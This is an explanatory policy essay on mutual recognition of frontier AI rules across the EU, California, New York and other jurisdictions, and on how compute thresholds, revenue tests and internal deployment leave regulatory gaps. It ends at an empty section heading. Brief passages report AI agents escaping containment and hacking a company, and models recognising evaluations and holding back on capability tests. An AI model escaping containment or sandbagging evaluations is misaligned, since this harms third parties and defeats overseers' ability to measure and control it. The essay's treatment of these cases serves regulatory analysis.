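# Mutual recognition of frontier AI rules and the regulatory gaps that open as capabilities advance

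## What mutual recognition is and which AI rules exist to be recognised

Under mutual recognition, jurisdictions accept each other's rules, test results or certificates as sufficient, so a product that has passed in one country need not pass again in another. Governments have used it for decades for goods such as telecoms equipment and medicines. It might also suit frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, because a few companies build them and people nearly everywhere use them.

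Suppose a company trains such a model in California. Before release, it gives access to the UK's AI Security Institute in London, one of several government bodies, usually called AI safety institutes, that evaluate advanced AI. It then sells the model to customers in Paris. California law requires the company to publish how it manages catastrophic risk, but no official there approves the model. The London institute has run an evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold), but only because the company agreed to it. The European Union's AI Office in Brussels supervises the company's duties under EU law. The company can show the Office its London results, but no agreement obliges the Office to accept them.

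"Home regulator" usually means the authority that first reviews a developer or model, and "host regulator" means the authority that relies on that review. Even assigning these roles is awkward here, because the company is based in California and the testing happened in London.

The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co‑operation matter and what is it?* gives three broad reasons why regulators cooperate: some problems exceed any one regulator's reach, divergent rules cost firms money, and expertise is scarce enough to be worth pooling. The cost to firms is usually the main reason for traded goods, but the other two probably matter more for frontier AI.

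### Four ways to make a foreign review count

Harmonisation means making the rules of several jurisdictions the same. If California and the EU had identical rules, they could not disagree about whose rules were good enough, though they could still disagree about who had applied them properly.

Under mutual recognition of rules, each side keeps its own rules but treats products that are lawful under the other's as lawful on its own market, because it accepts that both sets of rules protect people about equally well. This is rare. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, found only two examples for goods, the EU's internal market and the Trans-Tasman arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both are part of much deeper economic unions, with harmonised rules for some products and shared political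 institutions. The EU also has a court that can overrule a member state.

Mutual recognition of test results is more limited, and it is what most treaties called "mutual recognition agreements" provide. It covers conformity assessment, which is testing, inspection or audit that shows whether a product or firm meets stated requirements. The importing country keeps its own rules and accepts that named bodies abroad are competent to test against them. In the example, Brussels would set the requirements and London would run the tests to Brussels's specification. Correia de Brito and colleagues counted more than 130 such agreements. They explain that the gains tend to be small because most of the cost of selling across borders comes from differences between the rules, which an agreement about testing doesn't change.

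One-sided recognition needs no treaty. The host regulator makes an equivalence finding, a decision that foreign rules achieve the result its own rules require, and takes on no obligation to the other country in return. Under an equivalence regime, the host admits nothing until it has approved it, often case by case, whereas under mutual recognition of rules it must admit everything unless it can justify an exception.

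Real arrangements mix these. The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from the TACD, a forum of American and European consumer groups, says mutual recognition can rest on harmonised rules, on equivalence or on the importing side's standards. Under the EU's "enhanced" agreements, a neighbouring country must align its rules with the EU's before its certificates are accepted. Governments that use the same methods to test chemicals accept one another's safety data, which the OECD estimates saves more than €309 million a year.

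### Cassis de Dijon and the duties of WTO members

Lawyers trace mutual recognition of rules to the Cassis de Dijon judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Communities, *Rewe-Zentral AG v Bundesmonopolverwaltung für Branntwein* (1979). In September 1976 Rewe-Zentral, a cooperative in Cologne, asked the German spirits monopoly for permission to import a French blackcurrant liqueur. The monopoly replied that Rewe could import the liqueur but not sell it, because German rules required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol and cassis has between 15 and 20%.

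Germany defended the minimum alcohol content on grounds of health and fair dealing. Its government argued that weak drinks build up a tolerance for alcohol more easily than strong ones do, and that they have an unfair price advantage because tax makes alcohol the most expensive ingredient. The judges rejected these arguments because German shops already sold plenty of weak drinks, people diluted many of the strong ones, and a label showing origin and alcohol content would tell buyers what they needed to know. They saw no valid reason to keep out a drink that had been "lawfully produced and marketed" in another member state.

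The ruling created a presumption that a host state can rebut. Where no common rules exist, a state may still block a product if its rule is necessary for what the court called mandatory requirements, among them public health, fair trading, consumer protection and effective tax supervision. Germany had also objected more broadly that if lawful sale in one country opened every market, "a single Member State could enact legislation for the whole Community", and the weakest rules would prevail. The court did not really answer this objection in general terms. It held that minimum alcohol levels did not protect anything important enough to outweigh free trade. Germany's fear is closely related to regulatory arbitrage, which means placing an activity in a jurisdiction because its rules are weaker.

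The reasoning transfers badly to frontier AI in at least one respect. A label could replace the German rule because the person drinking the liqueur could read it. If somebody uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, a label would not have helped the hospital, because it never bought the model. A host state refusing a model on safety grounds would therefore have a far stronger case than Germany had.

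Countries outside a union of that kind have weaker obligations. For members of the World Trade Organization, the main ones are in the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*. Article 2.7 requires members to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign technical regulations as equivalent if they are satisfied that those regulations fulfil the objectives of their own regulations, but a government can still decline after considering them. Article 6 is firmer about test results, which members must accept "whenever possible" if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives an assurance equivalent to their own. They may first want consultations about whether the foreign testing bodies are competent and will remain so, and they may accept results only from bodies that the exporting government has designated. The same article encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition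 agreements when another member asks.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to frontier models. The agreement covers products, "including industrial and agricultural products", and a company that sells access to a model on its own servers looks more like a service supplier. The agreement also allows national security to justify a trade-restricting regulation. *Recital 127*, an explanatory paragraph of the EU's AI Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online, does cite the WTO agreement and urges the European Commission to explore recognition agreements with other countries. But the recital, like Article 39 of the Act, concerns the independent bodies that certify products. The Act gives those bodies a role for some "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in certain medical devices, but none in the duties for general-purpose models.

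### Three kinds of gap

A regulatory gap is a risk that no competent authority has both the legal power and the practical means to address. Mutual recognition helps with some gaps and could worsen others, depending on what caused them.

Under mutual recognition, a country can accept a foreign evaluation in place of its own only if it requires an evaluation, and many jurisdictions have no such legal requirement. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the legislation, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Sixteen address at least three of four subjects: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and of the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU legally requires model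 developers to evaluate their models.

Elsewhere a rule applies but the authority cannot enforce it. The countries in that survey have to govern models built by foreign companies that they can neither license nor tax, and almost all of their evaluation bodies lack the power to act on what they find. This is the strongest case for recognition, since a host country that cannot inspect a developer could rely on a home regulator that can, but it depends entirely on how much the home regulator can do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) sets out California's approach in detail. Developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. A foreign government that relied on California would depend on how well that checking works, and the state is still making basic choices about it, such as how detailed a company's safety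 framework should be.

The remaining kind of gap appears when each regulator assumes that another has checked, so nobody acts even though somebody has the power and the means. California might hold the company's published framework and assume that experts in London have tested the model. The London institute might share its findings and assume that someone with legal power will act on them. The EU might rely on the fact that two competent governments have already been involved. Gaps like this are hard to document before an accident, but the division of labour that allows them is already visible inside the EU. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) describes a split under which the AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, while national authorities keep areas such as policing, border control and financial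 institutions. A bank that used such a system could have two supervisors, each with some reason to think the other was responsible for a shared risk. Careless recognition would add to the problem, because recognition is meant to let the host regulator stop checking for itself.

### Which frontier rules exist

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS that covers the period up to June 2026, compares the EU's rules with those of the American states. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026). Several of the laws use a compute threshold, which is the number of computing operations used in training above which legal duties apply.

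| Rules | Who has duties | Main duties | Must outsiders review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (since August 2025) | Providers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or that the AI Office designates | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | Not under the Act. Yes, with exceptions, for companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice |
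| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; assess and reduce catastrophic risks; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | No. Developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers above the same computation and revenue lines | Publish a safety framework; assess and reduce catastrophic risks; report incidents | No. Same disclosure as in California |
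| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, and the auditors who review them | Much as in California | Yes, an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (since January 2026) | Companies whose AI systems exceed a compute threshold set by decree | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life; monitor and respond to safety incidents | No. Companies send their results to the science ministry |
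| China, targeted rules | Providers of particular services, such as generative AI for the public | Security assessment and filing for services that can sway public opinion | The cyberspace regulator examines the filings |
| United States, federal | Nobody; no binding statute | Voluntary testing before release, by agreement | No |

China regulates AI by type of service rather than by model capability, and it is still adding rules. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) noted new rules for intelligent agents in June. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the London institute, has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A June 2026 executive order kept such early access voluntary. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for frontier regulation before it and had passed none, according to Transformer's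 *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

The United Kingdom also seems not to have legislated, although its institute is among the best known. Its most recent step was to obtain promises from companies. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed ten "Dumfries House Principles", which a private foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. The country can supply good tests for others to recognise, but it has no legal requirement of its own that a foreign test could satisfy.

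### What a host could actually recognise

The laws look alike on paper. CSIS finds four measures in every framework it compared: a written safety framework, its publication, an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risks. The laws are similar because many of the same companies, academics and campaigners took part in drafting on both sides of the Atlantic. Their similarity should make recognition easier, because a company could write one safety framework and file it in several places.

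The first obstacle to mutual recognition is that the frameworks cover different risks. The American state laws deal with catastrophes, broadly events that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, or a loss of control over the model. The EU's regime adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and a single death can count as a serious incident. A risk assessment that fully satisfies California may therefore leave out risks that the EU requires it to cover. California could accept most of an EU assessment and lose little, which suggests that early recognition, if it comes, may well be one-way.

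A second difficulty is that traditional mutual recognition agreements, as Correia de Brito and colleagues describe them, cover only products that the law already requires a third party to check before sale. As the last column of the table shows, frontier AI law has almost no such requirements. Illinois comes closest, but its annual audits review developers and do not clear particular models for the market. The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators, but a signatory can do without them if its model resembles one already considered safe or if it cannot find suitable experts.

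This scarcity results from political fights. CSIS recounts that New York's bill at first required outside evaluation but lost the requirement under fierce opposition, and that California's legislators added one in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. During the arguments over the EU's Code, industry complained that the requirement went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired one of the drafting groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Most of what a host could recognise today is therefore a developer's own account of its own tests. The equivalent for goods in trade law is the supplier's declaration of conformity, which regulators accept for some products. Whether they should accept it for frontier AI is much more doubtful. Even the legal duties are recent. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,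 Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management in the field as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to turn parts of it into law.

A search of the web and recent news in early December 2026 found no mutual recognition agreement for frontier models. A year earlier, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) had complained in *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* that AI certification schemes in general were multiplying without such agreements. Governments have since signed looser agreements. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced in October, the two countries will share information on frontier risks, explore coordinated evaluations and work together on technical standards, but neither has promised to treat the other's evaluation as its own. In November, signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*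 (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

Mutual recognition remains a proposal. In *AI Safety Can't Wait*, a policy paper from December 2026, Microsoft asks governments to align their evaluation specifications, standards of evidence and required qualifications for evaluators, so that they can recognise one another's assessments "where requirements and methods are equivalent". Microsoft sells AI on several continents, so it probably would not ask for this if governments already did it.

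## How advancing capabilities open gaps in national rules

A law on frontier AI needs a trigger, a test that decides whether the law applies to a given model or company. The four main candidates are the amount of computation used in training, the company's revenue, the model's release on a market, and an assessment of the model's capability. The first three appeal to legislators mainly because they are fairly easy to check. But legislators are worried about capability, and the other three become less reliable indicators of it as the technology advances. A dangerous model can therefore appear without triggering any law, even in a place whose law would have covered an equally dangerous model two years earlier.

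### What the two compute thresholds do

An operation is a single addition or multiplication that a computer performs. The EU and California thresholds differ by a factor of ten and have different legal effects.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a model is classed as a systemic risk, which brings additional duties. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, which the Commission may accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria that include benchmark results, training data and number of users.

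California's SB 53, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, and a "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but only large ones must publish a safety framework. The law has no process for a company to argue that a model above the compute threshold should be exempt, or for officials to add a model below it. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside the definition even if experts in Sacramento became convinced that it could help somebody build a biological weapon.

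The EU and California differ just as much in who can change the thresholds. The Commission can amend the EU threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. In California, only the Legislature can change the thresholds. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but amendments removed this power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Instead, the Department of Technology sends the Legislature recommendations every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027.

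### How a capability slips under the line

Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs C₀ operations today will need C₀ / 6ᵗ after t years.

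The table starts from a capability that needs slightly more than 10²⁶ operations, so that both laws cover it at first. The right-hand columns repeat the calculation with a threefold improvement.

| Years later | Operations needed, sixfold a year | Above which threshold? | Operations needed, threefold a year | Above which threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | Both | 10²⁶ | Both |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | EU only | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | EU only |
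| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | Neither | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | EU only |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | Neither | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Neither |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for the capability falls below the California threshold almost immediately, but the EU's stricter threshold covers it for about 15 months longer (log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years). At the threefold rate, the extra coverage lasts about 25 months.

The calculation assumes that the sixfold average across many skills applies to any particular dangerous skill, but the compute needed for that skill could fall faster or more slowly. It also assumes that a new method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this may be wrong, because many innovations do little at small scales and much more at large ones. In an example with made-up numbers,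 a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A developer who uses such a method to shrink a run loses part of the benefit, which is why the slower rate is worth showing.

The calculation also shows what a developer could do if it knew the new methods and wanted to save computation. Leading companies usually use the saved computation to build a better model, and they keep many of their methods secret. Their newest models may stay above the threshold for some time, while companies a year or two behind reach the same capability below it.

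Lawyers initially expected the law to cover too many models rather than too few. In October 2025, Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* predicted that cheaper computing and heavy investment would push more models over the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the law might reach beyond the frontier. Both problems can occur at the same time. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of that size, including companies whose models are unremarkable. As algorithms improve, developers can train dangerous models with fewer operations. Raising the threshold would exempt more dangerous models and lowering it would cover more harmless ones, so no single value fixes both problems.

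Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer a question. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe what happened after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a 10²⁶ threshold, in September 2024. Many people expected OpenAI's next frontier model to be much larger than GPT-4. The company instead released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering and which did better on many tasks when given longer to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. A customer who pays for more thinking time can get more capability from the same model without any change in its training compute.

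### What Anthropic's disclosure means for coverage

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. The compute figures would have surprised people who expected model size to keep rising quickly. In March 2025, the writer Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025).

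"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In the LessWrong discussion of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶. He guessed that one of them, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10²⁶, and that matching it with this year's better methods would still take about 10²⁶. These are an outsider's guesses, but if they are roughly right, the California threshold still covers the very largest models. According to the same discussion, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, so Anthropic did not get under the threshold by leaving that stage out.

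Under California's law, Anthropic becomes a frontier developer once it begins training a single model above 10²⁶ operations, and its revenue makes it a large one. But the law requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a *frontier model*, and its duties on safety frameworks, internal use and incidents also concern frontier models. A Claude model below the threshold therefore triggers none of these duties, however capable it is. Anthropic can publish the same information voluntarily, and has commercial reasons to, but a foreign regulator that relied on California's law would then depend on the company's willingness to do so.

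The EU's rules leave a smaller gap, because a model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations still falls under the presumption, and the Commission can designate one below that range. It is unclear how far below 10²⁶ the Claude models were, though backslashN quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less".

Kaplan also said that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which may matter as much for enforcement. California's statute directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that people other than the developer can verify. If well-informed outsiders consistently misjudge training compute, a regulator without access to the company's records probably can't tell whether a model exceeds the compute threshold.

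### Which operations count

Coverage also depends on how a law counts compute. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on a base model, 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, and another 2 × 10²⁵ on an updated version. The update's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the threshold even though no single stage does. If the company instead trains a new model from scratch with better methods, the count restarts at zero. The rule therefore works well against splitting one large run into pieces, but it does not account for gains in training efficiency.

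The two laws differ on distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data as part of training, whereas California's definition doesn't mention it. Suppose training a small model takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and generating its training data with a large model takes another 5 × 10²⁴. The total under the EU's approach is 1.3 × 10²⁵, enough for the presumption to apply. Neither provision mentions the operations used to train the large model, even though much of the small model's ability comes from it.

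Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions that a statute would have to settle. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a regulator must decide whether to count the repeated work. If models learn continuously after release, every use might count as training, and the threshold would no longer separate strong models from popular ones. Another question arises when a covered model discovers a better design and its developer uses it to train a successor below the threshold. If states answered these questions differently, a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another even though both statutes set the same threshold. Companies would also have a reason to choose whichever accounting method kept their models just below it.

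California's definitions also have a gap concerning people who modify somebody else's model. A frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computation. A small firm that trains away an existing frontier model's safeguards uses only a tiny fraction of that amount, so the result may be a frontier model with no frontier developer responsible for it. This case arises mainly with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

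### Models that never leave the company

Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Laws that applied only once a model was released missed little when the model's main effects came from customers using it. Companies now use unreleased models to write code and do research, and even a test can harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the hack serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*.

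Under the EU's AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the EU market. The Act's definition of such a model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. A company that plans to sell its model in Europe may have to notify the European Commission during training, and its risk assessment must then include risks that stem from development. A company with no such plan has a good argument that it has no obligations under the Act. Recital 97 also exempts a developer's own model when it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect anyone's rights. It is debatable whether a model used to design a future product is essential to that product.

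California regulates more of what happens inside the company. A large frontier developer must cover catastrophic risks from internal use in its safety framework and periodically send the state a summary of any assessments of those risks. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't check them. The company doesn't need official approval before it starts using a model, and the duty applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

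A developer in California could train a research model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and use it only to run its own experiments. The model would be well above the EU threshold, but EU law would not cover it because it would not be on the EU market. California law would not count it as a frontier model. Neither law would require anyone to assess it, even if it were the most capable model in the world. Having both laws does not close this gap, because the EU's covers internal models poorly, California's covers efficient models poorly, and this model is both internal and efficient.

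In November 2026 the Governor of California published recommendations that would close much of this gap (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these recommendations, which are not yet binding, companies would undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

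### Triggers based on capability

Since the concern is capability, the obvious fix is to write it into the law. A model would be covered if it could, for example, substantially help a novice trying to make a biological weapon, regardless of how much computation was used to train it.

But somebody has to find out what the model can do before anyone knows whether the law applies, and usually only the developer can. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties tend to emerge during training, and that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They think much of the purpose of frontier regulation is to help governments understand such dangers in advance, which a rule can't do if it applies only once the danger is clear.

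The funder Open Philanthropy warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track for the role policymakers expected of them. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains one reason. Developers justify releasing a model partly by showing that its capabilities stop short of some danger level, and a test can show this only if the model fails it. Once models pass every available test, the tests can no longer set an upper limit on their capabilities. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem.

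These objections apply mostly to exempting models from regulation. Passing a demanding test of hacking skill is good evidence that a model has the skill, so a regulator can reasonably decide to cover it. But a model may fail because the testers used poor methods or because it held back. Capability assessment is therefore a much safer basis for adding models to a list than for exempting them.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first and usually largest stage of training. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. Loss would capture many of the efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses, because it measures the result of training rather than the amount of compute used. But it is measured before reinforcement learning, so it misses gains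 from the stage that made o1 so much better than its predecessors. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the company. They suggest choosing which developers to cover by their total yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing. Such rules would have applied to OpenAI when it released o1-mini, and Anthropic's duties would not depend on whether a given Claude model had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations or 11 × 10²⁵. The rules would cover everything a large developer does, including internal deployment and matters not tied to any one model, such as protecting secret algorithms or catching an employee who sabotages safety systems. American law already regulates banks and insurers as institutions because their products change quickly.

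California already uses a weak version, a $500 million revenue test that applies only in addition to the compute test. Revenue is a poor measure, and spending is a better one. A laboratory that spends billions on research but sells nothing has no revenue, and one that grows quickly gets a grace period because the law uses the previous year's revenue. In January, the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure that would define "frontier AI companies" by their research activity and scale and give a new commission authority over them. The Governor of California went further in November by recommending baseline standards for all AI companies.

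A spending test can still miss companies that reach a dangerous capability after the leader does. Suppose a leading company spends $300 million on computing to reach such a capability. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and computing prices stay the same, another company could reach it for $50 million one year later, or for about $8 million after two years. The leader would remain covered, but a company that spends $8 million would not count as a large developer under any plausible spending test, even though its model would have the same dangerous capability.

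Whether this is a serious objection depends on what "frontier" regulation is for. Toner and Fist, who ran early workshops on the question for two Washington think tanks, distinguished two meanings of the word. It can refer to models that push the limits of what AI can do, in which case older models drop out as capabilities advance, or to any model above a certain level of risk, in which case the category keeps growing. Toner and Fist preferred the first definition because it directs attention to what governments understand least. Company-based rules suit that aim very well, but a government that wants to control a dangerous capability wherever it turns up needs another tool for small developers.

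### Regular updating, with compute as a first filter

The simplest fix is to keep the thresholds and update them often, but updates can be slow. In California, if the Legislature acts on the first recommendations during 2027, a new definition would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, two years after the law did. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, it would have fallen by a factor of 36 by then. To keep covering the same capability, the Legislature would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to about 2.8 × 10²⁴. That threshold would cover many ordinary models and would be out of date again within months.

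The delay was partly deliberate. *Trust but Verify* describes the dilemma behind SB 53 as a choice between acting too early, which may entrench rules that don't work, and waiting, which may leave the public exposed. Leaving changes to elected legislators also protects companies from an official who might widen the law at will, but it means the trigger can change only as fast as legislators can pass a new law. The EU's delegated acts should be faster, and the Commission's power to designate individual models should be faster still, because using it doesn't require changing a numerical threshold.

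Even so, compute is worth keeping as a first filter. Developers plan their computing in advance, so they can tell a regulator about a large run before the model exists, whereas a capability test requires a model to test. Computing operations are also easier to define than dangerousness, though counting them is difficult. Toner and Fist noted that a threshold automatically exempts small developers. Compute also still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

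They also warned against relying on it alone, and compared it to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led customers to split large payments into smaller ones. Participants in their workshops considered adding other criteria, such as benchmark results, development cost and number of users. A law could start with a narrow definition and use these criteria to include more models, or start with a broad one and let companies qualify for an exemption, and the AI Act does some of both.

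The filter causes less trouble if crossing it only obliges a company to tell the regulator about a model. The threshold can then be low, because notification is a small burden when the model turns out to be harmless. The regulator can look at the company's other work and any evidence of capability, and impose heavier duties where they seem justified. The rules would cover large developers as companies, including their internal work, and officials could designate a small developer's model when evidence of danger appeared. The EU can designate models but lacks broad coverage of internal work, while California has part of that coverage but cannot designate models. Such a design would still miss a small developer that nobody had noticed, but it would have caught most of the cases described above.

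### Recognising an outdated trigger

Mutual recognition carries these gaps from one jurisdiction to another. Suppose Canada copied California's definition and the two agreed to accept each other's filings. A company in Toronto then trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it in both places. Neither government has a filing to send, because the model does not count as a frontier model under either law. No authority would have examined the model, even though the agreement was working as intended.

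California's statute makes this kind of convergence more likely. When the Department of Technology recommends a new definition, it must take into account similar thresholds in international standards, and it must align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. This helps companies, which would otherwise have to count their operations several different ways. But if each government bases its threshold on the others', an outdated threshold can persist everywhere. Writing the threshold into an agreement would make it even harder to change, because any update would have to wait for the slowest legislature.

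When jurisdictions use different triggers, one can catch models that another misses, as long as mutual recognition leaves both triggers in place. If the EU accepted a Californian risk assessment for a model that both laws cover, it would save the company some work and lose little coverage. If it also accepted California's decision about which models need assessing, it would give up its presumption of systemic risk for models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, a range that may include most of the Claude models released in 2026. A host regulator can reasonably rely on a review that took place, but the lack of one may mean only that the model fell below the compute threshold in an old statute.

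## How one regulator decides that another's rules are good enough

Even when two countries' laws cover the same model, the host regulator must find the foreign rules equivalent to its own before it can accept them instead. No government seems to have made an equivalence finding for frontier models. Financial and privacy regulators have made many, and they tend to follow similar steps.

### From the required result to withdrawal

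Suppose Canada passes a law requiring AI developers to protect their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. A company that already follows the EU's security rules asks the Canadian government to accept compliance with those rules instead.

Canadian officials begin by writing down the result their law is meant to achieve. "Good security" is too vague for a comparison, but a usable version might be that neither a well-funded criminal group nor a single dishonest employee should be able to copy the weights. The wording can decide the outcome, because most existing rules would fail if Canada also wanted protection against foreign intelligence services.

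The officials then compare the foreign rules with that result. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commit to defending against outside criminals and insiders, which appears to match it. The AI Act itself requires only "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", so Ottawa might reasonably accept only the Code's signatories.

Canada would next look at how well the EU enforces its rules. It would want to know how many people in the EU's AI Office understand data-centre security, whether they have ever inspected a developer, and what happened to companies that fell short. A new law has little or no enforcement record, so Canada might have to judge the Office by its powers and budget.

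If Canada finds the EU's rules mostly good enough, it can accept them with conditions. It might require a company to report any theft to Canadian regulators as well as EU ones, and ask EU regulators to share their inspection findings. Conditions let a country fix a narrow weakness without rejecting all the foreign rules.

Canada also needs a date for reviewing the decision, and a list of events that would trigger an earlier review, such as a change in EU law or a serious theft. A new version of the model can also undermine the finding, even if no law has changed. If the review goes badly, Canada withdraws its acceptance and the company has to follow Canadian rules again. That threat is credible only if Canada still has people who can apply those rules, and it may not after five years of relying on Brussels.

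### Comparing results and comparing clauses

Officials can compare two laws clause by clause or by result. In a clause-by-clause comparison, they look for each domestic requirement in the foreign law. If Canadian law requires two employees to approve any copying of the weights and EU law does not, the EU fails. When officials compare by result, they ask whether a thief would fail anyway, perhaps because European companies keep the weights on hardware that makes bulk copying impossible.

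Comparing rules clause by clause is predictable and easy for a court to check, but it excludes foreign rules that work equally well by other means. Applied strictly, it requires harmonisation. Comparing the rules' results avoids this problem, but only if someone can measure those results.

It is very hard to judge frontier AI rules by their results, because the result that matters most is usually the absence of a catastrophe. A year without one is very weak evidence that a country's rules work, since countries with no rules also avoided catastrophe that year. Officials will probably fall back on comparing the text of the rules unless they can agree on an intermediate measure, such as how often hired testers manage to steal a decoy copy of a model's weights.

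### The clearing house dispute, 2013 to 2016

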